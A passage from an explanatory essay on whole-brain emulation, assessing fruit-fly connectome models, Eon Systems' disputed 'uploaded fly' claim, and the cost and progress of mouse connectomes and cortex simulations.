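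The feeding result held up but was much weaker. Stimulating the sugar neurons at 100 Hz, the rate at which Shiu and colleagues had tuned their model, did not make MN9 fire. At 200 Hz, MN9 fired 1.9 times a second. Bitter and Ir94e neurons both suppressed that response, as they had in the original model, and the rewired copy never responded.

The weakness probably arose because the software found fewer synapses in the second fly. That fly's map has about 207 synapses per neuron, compared with 391 in FlyWire, so the same W_syn gives each neuron roughly half the input. If so, W_syn partly corrects for how many synapses the software detects in a given set of images, and modellers would have to retune it for every new brain. *From perception to valence*, an independent study of taste in flies, also adjusted W_syn, to control how far activity spread from the sugar neurons.

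Seven of the 15 pathways passed: sugar, bitter, two that trigger escape from a looming object, two for steering, and one for grooming. The steering passes are doubtful. The test was whether the model drove the legs harder on the stimulated side, but when Minnick and colleagues connected the network to a simulated body, this turned the fly the wrong way. Outside feeding and grooming, Shiu's settings work about half the time at best, although a better W_syn might fix some of the failures.

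Minnick and colleagues also found that every pathway in their model that supplied at least 2% of its target's input synapses could make the target fire at some strength of stimulation, while the seven that supplied 0.03% or less could not. This suggests that counting synapses would reproduce many of the model's yes-or-no predictions without simulation. But counting would not have predicted that JO-F neurons fail to excite aBN1, or that bitter cancels the response to sugar, because both depend on inhibition.

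### A model trained to see motion

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) takes nearly the opposite approach. It uses a machine-learning algorithm to find the properties of neurons instead of importing them from earlier studies. Its network represents the part of the brain that processes images from the eyes. According to *The (Butter)fly Dream* (2026), the network has 45,669 cells of 65 types, and the number and sign of the synapses between them come from the connectome and never change.

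The network has about 1.5 million connections, but training adjusts only 734 numbers: a resting level and a response time for each cell type, and 604 factors that scale the strengths of the connections between types. Cells of the same type share these numbers. The researchers trained the network to estimate optical flow, meaning how each part of an image is moving, without using recordings from real neurons. They then compared its cells with biologists' measurements in flies. *FlyHack* (2026), which stress-tests the model, credits it with predicting the response properties of many cell types.

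This is impressive because the model was not trained to match recordings. If the wiring and the task together push the model's cells towards their real behaviour, modellers might need fewer recordings than they feared. But the method needs a task, and it is much easier to say what the visual system is for than what a whole brain is for.

The wiring and the task did not fully determine how the model's neurons behaved. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 copies of the network from different starting points. Liu points out that two groups of copies performed the task almost equally well, with average errors of 5.297 and 5.316, although a type of motion-detecting neuron called T4c preferred opposite directions of movement in the two groups. At least one group must therefore have T4c wrong, and researchers could tell which only by recording from a real T4c cell, because the task scores are so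 close.

Researchers have also questioned how much of the network's ability comes from the real wiring. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) tested whether a network with the real wiring learns faster than a random one. The real wiring's early advantage disappeared when all the networks started from the same random settings and the randomly rewired networks kept each neuron's number of connections. Those networks trained for only 5 and 10 steps, so the finding concerns the start of learning.

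Liu gave each of the 50 trained networks a mirror-image version of its wiring. With suitable settings, the mirrored wiring could do nearly as well as the original. But with the settings trained on the original wiring, it did worse than spatially scrambled wiring in all 50 cases. A researcher who relied on that comparison would have wrongly concluded that the mirrored wiring was worse than the scrambled wiring.

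### What the models leave out

Shiu and colleagues list the model's main omissions, and several of them explain particular errors. For example, the model leaves out resting activity. A cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but not in the model. Phantom inhibits Scapula, which in turn inhibits Roundup, a neuron that drives feeding. In a real fly, Phantom probably works by quieting Scapula, so that Roundup is no longer inhibited. In the model, Scapula is already silent because there is no resting activity, so inhibiting it has no effect.

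Simply adding background activity does not solve the problem. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron random input at 2 Hz, the steering neurons behaved more as they do in real flies, where they reduce leg activity on one side. But the sugar response fell from 1.9 to 0.35 spikes a second and no longer passed the test. Modellers would need to know how active each kind of neuron normally is, which requires recordings.

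Gap junctions are missing too. The giant fibre, a large neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump, drives the jump muscle's motor neuron mainly through gap junctions, and the map shows only 13 chemical synapses between the two neurons. In the simulation, the signal stopped there until Minnick and colleagues manually added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side.

Neuromodulation probably explains why the model is wrong about Usnea, a cell type that strongly affects feeding in flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides. When they blocked neuropeptide production in those cells alone, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced.

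These gaps can combine to make the simulated sense of smell very unrealistic. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body. In Minnick and colleagues' simulation, two quite different odours each activated 68% of them, and the most active cells were nearly the same for both. Once started, the activity continued without an odour. The researchers attribute much of this to neurons that act partly through gap junctions in real flies but are far too strong in the model. They had to reduce one class of synapses to 15% of its strength to get realistic results. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026), which extends Shiu's model to learning, also relies on hand-chosen components, two of which change how the simulated brain processes smells.

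Some circuits also need much more precise wiring than reflexes do. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) trained networks on the wiring of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. Changing all the connection strengths by 1% raised the typical error in the remembered heading from 3 degrees to 21, whereas Shiu's feeding predictions barely changed when W_syn moved by 30%. Unlike a reflex, which only has to pass a signal along, a circuit that holds a memory has to keep its activity from growing or fading, and small errors build up.

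### What "predicts behaviour" means for the fly

Shiu's model predicts behaviour in the sense that it predicts whether a few known output neurons fire when researchers stimulate chosen sensory neurons, and which other cells this depends on. It doesn't predict how far or how fast the proboscis moves, since Shiu and colleagues don't expect its firing rates to be accurate. It can't predict anything a fly does spontaneously, because the simulated neurons never fire without stimulation. The model also doesn't represent hunger or thirst. The researchers dried out real flies for three hours before testing their response to water, but the simulated response is the same whether or not the fly has just drunk.

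A 2026 review, *Connectomes*, calls this kind of model "a twin of the wiring" rather than of the living brain. That seems fair, though it understates the feeding results, which include experimentally confirmed predictions about individual cell types.

The model may predict the feeding and grooming reflexes so well partly because they are nearly separate from the rest of the brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, a mathematical analysis of the same wiring, suggests that the fly's brain activity is best described by small, independent groups of neurons, so that stimulating one group has little effect on the others. If that is right, a model can get one reflex right while getting most of the brain wrong, and success with feeding is little evidence of whether the same model could handle smell, sleep or courtship. But this analysis is also a prediction from wiring, and it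 concludes that only perturbation experiments can settle the question.

Researchers have finished one of the five steps, the connectome, except for gap junctions and the many synapses not attached to neurons in the reconstruction. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an adult fly's neurons at single-cell resolution. Models predict activity and simple behaviour beyond the data they were fitted to. Shiu's model has also passed perturbation tests in living animals, which no worm or zebrafish model has done on this scale. It has no body, so it cannot show a broad range of behaviour.

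No model has kept anything that an individual fly learned. The simulations of smell learning form new memories but start with none from the fly that supplied the wiring. Shiu's model could not contain such memories unless they changed the number of synapses, because it treats every synapse as equally strong. The FlyWire fly was seven days old, and nobody can test what she had learned. To apply Kaufman's test, researchers would have to train at least two flies in opposite ways and map both brains. At FlyWire's pace, proofreading two maps would take 66 person-years, or much less if they covered only the mushroom body.

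## The simulated fly with a body, and whether it was an emulation

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company where Shiu is head of engineering, connected his brain model to a simulated body. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, posted a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself, walks on and starts to eat. He called this the first "multi-behavior brain upload" in the launch post, which is quoted in *The First whole-brain emulation* (Clark, 2026). Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, went further on 8 March, calling it "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). Two days later the company published a technical description that claimed much less.

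### How the virtual fly works

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes combining Shiu's leaky integrate-and-fire model of the brain with NeuroMechFly, a virtual body that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The body has 87 joints, and the MuJoCo physics engine calculates the forces on them and the contact between the feet and the ground.

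Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on the legs or proboscis activates taste neurons, and "virtual dust" activates touch-sensitive neurons on the antennae. The brain model computes its response, and Eon reads the activity of a few output neurons. Most of these are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The neuron type oDN1 sets the forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 steer, and a group of antennal descending neurons starts grooming. For feeding, Eon reads MN9, the proboscis motor neuron from Shiu's experiments. The body then moves, which changes what the fly senses.

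The simulated brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, which Eon concedes may be too slow for some behaviours. Fruit flies beat their wings about 200 times a second, so a virtual fly would complete three wingbeats in that time. Even a neuron firing 100 times a second would produce only one or two spikes between exchanges.

The output neurons adjust controllers, which are separate programs trained to imitate the movements of real flies, and the controllers move the legs. For walking, Eon slightly modified NeuroMechFly's existing controllers. The brain model can make the body speed up or turn left, but the controller determines where each of the six feet goes and when. Eon compares this to driving, where someone who knows the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake can predict a lot about a car without simulating its engine. But in a fly, much of what corresponds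 to the engine is made of neurons.

Vision barely affects what the virtual fly does, so Eon's engineers call it "somewhat 'decorative'". Eon runs Lappalainen's model of the visual system on what the fly sees and copies the activity into the corresponding neurons of the brain model. Stimulating neurons that detect looming objects activates escape neurons in the brain model, but Eon had not yet connected escape to the body.

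Eon Systems lists other limits. The virtual fly cannot learn, and it lacks hormones and internal states such as hunger. Real flies have more than 1,000 descending neurons, many of which work in groups, and Eon reads only a handful. The engineers also chose some important numbers by hand, such as how strongly a stimulus activates a sensory neuron and how sharply the body turns for a given amount of activity in a steering neuron. They write that the results do not yet prove that "structure alone is sufficient" to recover everything a fly does.

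### Where 91% and 95% came from

Andregg wrote that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy" using only the graph of connections, their strengths, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the leaky integrate-and-fire rule. The 91% is the share of Shiu and colleagues' 2024 predictions that agreed with experiments, and those predictions came from a model without a body. Eon does not seem to have published any comparison between the embodied fly and living flies, so its accuracy is unknown.

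The four ingredients also leave out the walking controllers and the hand-set links between brain and body. Andregg concluded that the brain's architecture captures much of the information that matters. That is a fair conclusion from the feeding experiments, but the walking in the video adds no support for it.

The launch post gives a higher figure. In the extract that Human Progress reprinted, Wissner-Gross wrote that Shiu's model had predicted motor behaviour "at 95% accuracy", without saying where the number came from. It matches the model's score on the screen of 106 cell types, where always answering "no" would also have scored well. If the 95% comes from there, the post presented the score on one rather easy test as the model's accuracy on behaviour in general.

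Wissner-Gross also denied that the video showed "a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology", meaning a program trained by reward to move like a fly. His denial may be literally true, because Eon says it set the links by hand and the controllers learned by imitation. However, The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon did use reinforcement learning. Either way, the walk comes from a trained program that mimics flies.

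### What the critics said

Kenneth Hayworth, the brain-scanning specialist who had discussed worm simulations with Kaufman years earlier, was a private adviser to Eon. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he said publicly that his most important advice had been not to declare a fly uploaded without "damn good evidence", and that Eon had ignored it. Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment.

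Most critics focused on how little the brain model has to do. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the connectome and produce much the same video by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in balance and gait can hide a brain model's mistakes by turning noisy or badly timed signals into normal steps. The virtual world may also be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment.

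Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at Janelia, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. He is probably right about walking, but such a fly might not feed, because sugar almost never made MN9 fire when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the model's connection strengths. The feeding scene is still not good evidence for the model, since they had tuned it to produce that response. Grooming was a real prediction, but they had already confirmed part of it in living flies in 2024. Adding the body therefore produced new behaviour to watch without providing a new test of the brain model.

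Some of the criticism went too far, because the model does include neurotransmitters and connection strengths, though only as estimates. According to an article from The Verge that TechYes reproduces, Aran Nayebi, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said the system was "not even close" to capturing the fly's full brain, because it includes the connections between cells but not the neurotransmitters involved or the strength of the connections.

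In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington replied by connecting a network based on the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. They kept the worm network fixed and used reinforcement learning to train another network to translate its activity into leg movements, and the fly walked. Since a worm has no legs, the walking cannot show that the brain model was right for the body. The same doubt applies to a model that combines a real fly connectome with the same kind of trained translator.

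The experiment is a weaker rebuttal of Eon than it first appears, partly because Eon had released no paper, preprint or code for the embodied fly that the group could test. Eon also says it set its links by hand, whereas Brunton's group trained theirs. Brunton and colleagues suggested that a random network would have worked as well in the sphinx as the worm's, but peer reviewers noted that they had not tried one. One reviewer pointed out that worms crawl with a rhythm, so the worm network might have supplied something useful for walking. Another asked how the group could have known that their model was meaningless if they had not built it to be. A perturbation test would help answer that question, but nobody has reported one on Eon's embodied fly.

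Eon partly backed down on its wording. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". Andregg told The Verge that he did not think of uploading as binary and that it had different levels. Preserving Hope replies that, on this view, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload, as is any model that uses anatomical wiring. It is reasonable to treat emulation as a matter of degree, and Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on seven scales for the same reason. But Andregg's announcement did not specify a level, and most people who read that a company has uploaded an animal will assume that it copied the whole animal. Eon said in its technical description that it was drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is.

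### Emulation or simulation, part by part

The dispute is easier to settle for each part of the system than for the whole.

| Part | What Eon used | How it compares with a real fly |
|---|---|---|
| Central brain | One fly's wiring, with identical simple neurons | A coarse emulation of some feeding and grooming circuits; mostly untested elsewhere |
| Motion vision | Real wiring, with neuron properties found by training | Predicts many cells' responses, but barely affects this fly |
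| Signals from the world to the senses | Known sensory neurons, with strengths set by hand | An approximation |
| Signals from the brain to movement | A few known output neurons, with effects set by hand | An approximation |
| Nerve cord | Trained controllers | A simulation at best, since it copies the outputs and not the neurons |
| Body | Scanned anatomy in a physics engine | A physical model, with nothing neural to emulate |
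| Learning and internal state | Nothing | Missing |

Under Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, the simulated fly's walking does not count as evidence of emulation. A real fly has about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, and their activity is part of the internal state that an emulation has to reproduce. Eon's system has no such neurons. Its controllers are part of G, the rule that turns the model's state X into outputs, and a G that already contains a walking program can produce a walk almost regardless of X.

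An emulation also copies a particular brain, and it is hard to say which fly's brain this simulation copies. Its wiring comes from the FlyWire female, its body comes from a scan of another fly, and its controllers imitate the recorded movements of others. According to the Carboncopies Foundation, the visual model's builders based it on a repeated circuit template sampled from many places in the connectome, so it doesn't represent any single animal. The foundation says that a real upload would carry one individual's memories, show the internal compass activity of a living fly, and have to match the animal's neural activity even when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

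### The milestone Eon claimed and the one it demonstrated

Eon claimed to have uploaded an animal. It demonstrated a model of nearly a whole fly brain exchanging signals with a simulated body, which was probably a first for a connectome of that size, though BAAIWorm had done something similar with 136 worm neurons in 2024. Preserving Hope says that nobody in fly neuroscience would have objected if Eon had described the work in roughly those words.

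Outsiders could not properly check even the smaller achievement. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had released code for the brain model, most of which was already public, but not for the new part, the link to the body. With the missing code, anyone could have replaced the brain with a script or a shuffled connectome and counted how many behaviours the simulated fly still produced.

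Eon's simulated fly does little to advance fly emulation on the five steps. It has a body but only a few behaviours, and trained controllers perform most of them. It keeps nothing that the FlyWire fly had learned.

Eon's launch post nevertheless argued that if a fly brain can control a body in simulation, emulating a mouse brain becomes a question "of scale, not of kind". The Decoder reports that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026) reports that Eon was raising money for the mouse project and that Wissner-Gross expected people to be able to move their minds to the cloud in 5 to 10 years. Untapped Ventures, an investor, says Eon's method combines expansion microscopy with extensive recordings of neural activity.

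The fly demonstration gives little support to the claim about scale. Eon could steer the body only because biologists had spent decades finding out which neurons make a fly turn, walk or groom. Eon also needed ready-made controllers to do the walking. A larger computer would not supply that knowledge or those controllers for a mouse.

### A brain map that stops at the neck

Eon depended on controllers because FlyWire maps only the brain, and the motor neurons for the legs and wings are in the nerve cord, behind the neck. The map ends before the descending neurons from the brain reach anything that moves a leg. Feeding was easier to connect because the motor neurons of the proboscis, including MN9, are in the brain. Andregg called the missing motor neurons a real limitation and said that Eon planned to scan both brain and body.

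Researchers had already mapped a nerve cord, but from a different fly. Helen Yang, a neurobiologist at Harvard, told AZoLifeSciences that the separate maps were useful, but that it was hard to understand how information moves between brain and body until someone could connect the two (*New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections*, 2026).

Two maps now cover both the brain and the nerve cord of a fly. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2025) describes one adult female. Its map, known as BANC, appeared in *Nature* on 8 June 2026. Berg and colleagues described a male in a 2025 preprint. According to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026), the male map has about 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, and its first full version came out on the same day as the *Nature* paper. The finished study of the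 male followed in *Cell* on 3 September.

The BANC team also identified which muscles and organs many of the neurons connect to, and simulated how signals spread through the network to estimate each neuron's influence on others. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports the main result, that the neurons controlling a body part usually get their strongest input from sensory neurons in that part. Weaker connections between the brain and the nerve cord link these local loops, and regions deep in the brain influence them only weakly. Rachel Wilson, one of the researchers, thinks local loops probably drive most actions.

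If she is right, replacing the nerve cord with a trained controller removes much of what generates a fly's behaviour. Behaviour would also be a poor test of the rest of the brain, because a model with a good nerve cord could walk and groom convincingly even if its regions for learning and navigation were badly wrong. But so far the loops have only been inferred from anatomy. Martha Bhattacharya, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told The Transmitter that someone still has to test them experimentally, because wiring does not always predict how neurons behave.

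### Testing a model with a nerve cord

With a joined map, a modeller could stimulate oDN1 and see whether the leg motor neurons start firing in a walking rhythm without a trained controller. To check whether the wiring is responsible, they could repeat the test on a rewired copy, as Minnick and colleagues did. They could then silence one type of nerve cord cell and compare the simulated legs with those of living flies with the same type silenced. With a map of each sex, they could also check whether the same settings work in two animals, and whether the male's wiring can produce the courtship song that only males sing with their wings.

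A connectome does not show how much force a muscle produces when its motor neuron fires, so modellers would still need to measure or assume it. Gap junctions are also still missing.

The first results are mixed. Minnick and colleagues found that Shiu's settings reproduced only about half of the pathways tested on the female map. *The cyborg fly* (2026), a preprint that uses both maps with existing simulated bodies, reports that reflexes survive when engineered parts move the body but, in the words of its subtitle, "coordination needs stand-ins". Eon also left leg coordination to its controllers.

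Other projects add training. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the FlyWire wiring into the controller of a simulated body, so the brain's connections help produce the movement. This is closer to a fly than a brain that only sends commands to a ready-made controller, but the FlyWire map still lacks a nerve cord.

The male map also prompted a wave of online demonstrations in September 2026, in which programmers connected the fly's wiring to the computer games Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined those whose code he could find. Most of these did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The programmer who made the fly play Beat Saber, a rhythm game, said it had overlearned a single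 track and could not play others. Some projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, which Mineault thinks makes the connectome irrelevant. He considers running a complete sensorimotor loop through an intact connectome an open research problem.

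## The mouse as the first mammal

People who work on emulation watch the mouse mainly because it is a mammal. Its neocortex, the sheet of tissue that covers much of the brain, has the same basic plan as ours, with six layers and similar classes of neuron. Most other parts of its brain also have well-studied human counterparts. Wissner-Gross argued that after the fly, a mouse brain would be only a question of scale, but the scale is daunting. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly, in roughly 10,000 times the volume. Zanichelli and colleagues think a mouse emulation is probably the milestone that would trigger massive investment in a human one.

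Mouse modellers also start with data that OpenWorm lacked. Biologists have measured the electrical behaviour of many types of cortical neuron and synapse, and have classified the cells by the genes they express.

A mouse differs from a human in more than size. The best-mapped piece of its brain is in the visual cortex, but its vision is poor enough to count as legal blindness in a human. Only about 8.6 million of its neurons are in the neocortex, while about 52 million, three quarters of the total, are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement.

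### One cubic millimetre of visual cortex

In 2016 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set up the MICrONS consortium to map a piece of mouse cortex together with its activity. The researchers first mapped a block a quarter of a millimetre long. They then mapped a cubic millimetre that spans all six layers of the cortex and includes three higher visual areas, and published the results in 2025.

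Researchers filmed the visual cortex of a living mouse with calcium imaging in 14 sessions of 80 minutes, spread over six days. The recordings cover about 75,000 excitatory neurons at 6 to 10 images a second, several times faster than the zebrafish recording. The researchers then sliced the same tissue and photographed it under electron microscopes, producing more than 1,000 terabytes of images. Their software found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

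People have checked very little of this. By January 2025 they had proofread the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output, of about 1,700 neurons, or about 1.4% of the total. This verified about 500,000 connections to cells inside the block, roughly 0.1% of the synapses that the software detected. Proofreading was still going on in 2026. The sample is very useful to biologists studying which types of cell tend to connect, but it is only a start towards copying the block.

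Even a perfect map of the MICrONS block of mouse brain would leave out much of what drives it, because the block is 0.2% of the brain and many of its axons come from cells outside it. Still, MICrONS measured wiring and activity in the same animal, which is also the most valuable feature of the zebrafish project.

### A model that predicts responses to new images

Modellers can predict activity in the mouse visual cortex quite well without wiring data. Wang and colleagues (not the group that recorded voltage in zebrafish) trained a neural network on 900 minutes of calcium recordings, made from about 67,000 neurons while mice watched natural films.

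The network has four parts. The first uses the film and the pupil's position to work out what image falls on the retina. The second represents the mouse's behaviour, such as its running speed. A shared core processes the output of both, and the last part converts the core's activity into a prediction for each neuron. The researchers trained the core on combined data from eight mice, then froze it and retrained only the other parts for each new mouse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this gave more accurate predictions than training a whole network on one mouse.

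The researchers tested the network on visual stimuli that it had not seen in training. They scored it with a normalised correlation:

CC_norm = CC / CC_max

Here CC is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, and CC_max is the highest correlation any model could reach, given that a neuron's responses vary between repeats of the same stimulus. If this variation limits every model to a correlation of 0.5, a model that reaches 0.4 scores 0.8. The ZAPBench scores for zebrafish are not adjusted for this limit.

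The simulated neurons also preferred the same orientations and positions in the visual field as the real ones, although nobody had trained them to. This makes the model useful after the mouse has died, since researchers can show it images that the animal never saw. A single core also works for several mice, which is a good sign because it suggests that their visual cortices do much the same thing.

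Even so, the model is a simulation, like the worm networks that learned from recordings alone. It also covers only vision, where researchers control the input and can show the same film repeatedly. Most of the brain has no comparable input that they can control and repeat.

### The price of a whole connectome

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published an estimate of the cost of a complete mouse connectome. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), imaging would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading $7–21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years, producing some 500,000 terabytes of images. The whole project would take up to 17 years.

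On those figures, proofreading accounts for at least 96% of the cost. Mouse neurons are much larger and more branched than fly neurons, and correcting one can take 40 hours or more, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. In 2019, Motta and colleagues reported reconstructing about 0.0005 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex in 4,000 person-hours. At that earlier rate, a whole mouse brain would take nearly two million person-years.

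Three developments have since made the estimate look too high. The most important is PATHFINDER, a program that Google Research released in May 2025. It learned from thousands of neurons that people had already corrected, so it can reject a join between two fragments if the result doesn't look like a real neuron. Schons writes that it speeds up human proofreading about 80 times, to 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour.

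Dividing Wellcome's proofreading cost by 80 gives roughly $90–260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging. The proofreading rate provides a second check. A mouse brain has a volume of about 450 billion cubic micrometres, so if the rate refers to hours of human work, proofreading would take 6.7 million hours, or about 3,350 person-years. That is a hundred times what FlyWire needed, but a large organisation could do it. Both calculations assume that the program works as well across a whole brain as it did in tests. That may be optimistic, because a mouse axon can run from one end of the brain to the other, and a single wrong break loses every connection beyond it.

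Expansion microscopy could make the imaging cheaper. Tavakoli and colleagues used a method called LICONN to swell mouse cortex about 16-fold and image it with a light microscope, sharply enough to trace every neuron. They imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 330 years for a whole mouse brain, so a five-year project would need 67 microscopes. A faster system, ExA-SPIM, can image a whole expanded mouse brain in a day for each colour of label and costs only $175,000 to $250,000, but its images are far too coarse for tracing every neuron. No one has yet combined its speed with LICONN's sharpness.

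Protein barcodes would make tracing easier. E11 Bio, a non-profit, uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own random mixture of 18 proteins, then stains the tissue in several rounds to see which proteins each cell contains. If every protein were either present or absent, there would be 2^18, or 262,144, possible barcodes. That is far fewer than the number of neurons in a mouse brain, but tracing software mostly has to tell neighbours apart. Barcodes also let it match two pieces of the same neuron across a gap of hundreds of micrometres. In tests, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with single-colour labels. The tests covered about 0.01 cubic millimetres of hippocampus, and the whole mouse brain is about 45,000 times larger.

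Cost estimates have fallen a long way as a result, but they differ. Schons's essay opens by saying there is now a path to a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, but later estimates that the first will cost low hundreds of millions and each further one tens of millions. The online summary by Zanichelli and colleagues lists a first mouse connectome among projects that cost upwards of $100 million.

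The low hundreds of millions of dollars seems the more believable figure, because it leaves room for both imaging and some human correction, but it is a forecast that depends on methods nobody has yet combined at scale. Schons says that a mouse connectome would fit within a billion dollars only if the whole process cost around $10 a neuron. His figure for proofreading alone in rodents is about 100 times that.

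### The ten-cubic-millimetre projects

The next test of these estimates is BRAIN CONNECTS, a five-year programme that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects. According to Schons, its goals are to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete wiring map by 2033.

The largest project that Zanichelli and colleagues describe has $33 million and involves Harvard, Google Research and several other institutions. They plan to image and proofread 10 cubic millimetres of the hippocampus, which would produce about 25,000 terabytes of images. Changes in NIH's priorities in early 2025 seem to have affected the project's funding, but in September 2025 the technical work appeared to be continuing without NIH money.

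The Allen Institute leads another project, which received about $6.1 million in its first year. It aims to image up to 10 cubic millimetres along a loop from the cortex through deeper regions and back, using two electron microscopes with 91 beams each. Either volume would be about ten times the size of the MICrONS volume and 2 to 3% of a mouse brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging the whole brain in five years would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. Scaling up the project's two microscopes gives about 90, since the brain is 45 times larger than the planned volume. The lower figure may assume that imaging takes up only part of the five years. The hippocampus budget is $33 million for 10 cubic millimetres, and at the same price the whole brain's 450 cubic millimetres would cost about $1.5 billion. Much of the money goes on developing methods, so the price should fall, but it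 would have to fall by a factor of 5 to 15 to match Schons's figures.

That makes these projects more informative than their 2 to 3% suggests. If one of them delivers a proofread volume by 2028, its costs will be fairly direct evidence of whether a whole mouse connectome would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or billions.

### Cortex built from statistics

Before a wiring map of the mouse was available, researchers built models of pieces of cortex from the averages they had, such as the density of each cell type and how often one type connects to another.

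The Blue Brain Project pioneered this approach with rats. Its most recent large model covers 36 cubic millimetres of the cortex that handles touch, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The team placed 60 types of cell at their measured densities and gave them realistic branches. They put connections wherever one cell's axon came close to another's receiving branches, then removed connections until the number of synapses matched measurements. They used random current in place of input from the rest of the brain.

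The model responds to a simulated whisker touch much as real cortex does, with timing that matches to within milliseconds. But critics have pointed out that its wiring is realistic only "in the statistical sense". As with the Hiroshima group's worm, quite different settings might also have matched the data. The tests were also oddly matched to the model, which represents a part of the cortex that does not mainly handle whiskers.

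The Allen Institute's model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, which Billeh and colleagues published in 2020, relies more on data from the circuit it represents. It contains about 52,000 detailed neurons in a column 0.8 millimetres across, surrounded by 179,000 point neurons that prevent unrealistic activity at the column's edge. Descriptions of the model therefore give either 50,000 or 230,000 neurons. Filters replace the eye and the thalamus, which relays visual signals to the cortex, so researchers can use any film as input.

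Billeh and colleagues adjusted the connections layer by layer until the model's firing matched recordings from living mice. They then compared its responses to moving stripes with those of real mice and tried versions with altered wiring. This led them to several predictions about how the visual cortex is connected, and independent experiments have confirmed some of them. In 2023, Rimehaug and colleagues found that the pattern of electric currents across the model's layers did not match real recordings, even though its firing rates did. They had to change connection strengths and add feedback from other areas to fix the mismatch.

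### A whole cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions announced that they had simulated a mouse's entire cortex on Fugaku, then the world's seventh-fastest supercomputer. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations is Changing How We Study the Brain* (2025) describes a model of almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. The title of the scientific paper gives 9 million neurons, as does *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which adds that the run used 145,728 of Fugaku's 158,976 computing nodes.

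Each neuron is modeled as a tree of hundreds of compartments. Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the work, told GeekWire this was impressive because such detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time. According to Neulite, the project that wrote the simulation software, the neuron models are "perisomatic". Perisomatic models concentrate the active ion channels around the cell body, so they represent a neuron's shape in more detail than its chemistry.

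The data on connections came from the Allen Connectivity Atlas, which shows how strongly regions of the brain connect to each other but not which neuron contacts which. The modellers therefore had to fill in the individual connections by rule. A small example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that 10% of the possible connections from one type of neuron to another exist. With 100 cells of each type, there are 10,000 possible connections and about 1,000 real ones, which could be arranged in

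C(10,000, 1,000) ≈ 10^1,410

different ways. A mouse has one of these arrangements, and the simulated cortex has another, chosen more or less at random. Experience might have shaped the mouse's version, so no memory could survive in the simulated one. Nor does any simulated neuron correspond to a particular real neuron, so researchers could run a perturbation test only on whole cell types.

Even as a model of a typical mouse, the simulation leaves out a lot. Arkhipov told GeekWire that getting the model to run did not make it complete or accurate, and that it lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and a detailed representation of sensory input. It includes only the cortex, which holds about one in seven of the brain's neurons. The video that accompanied the original version of the Allen Institute's announcement shows the cortex at rest, and the researchers announced no comparison with recordings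 from living mice. The model has about 2,900 synapses per neuron, whereas the MICrONS counts imply about 4,400.

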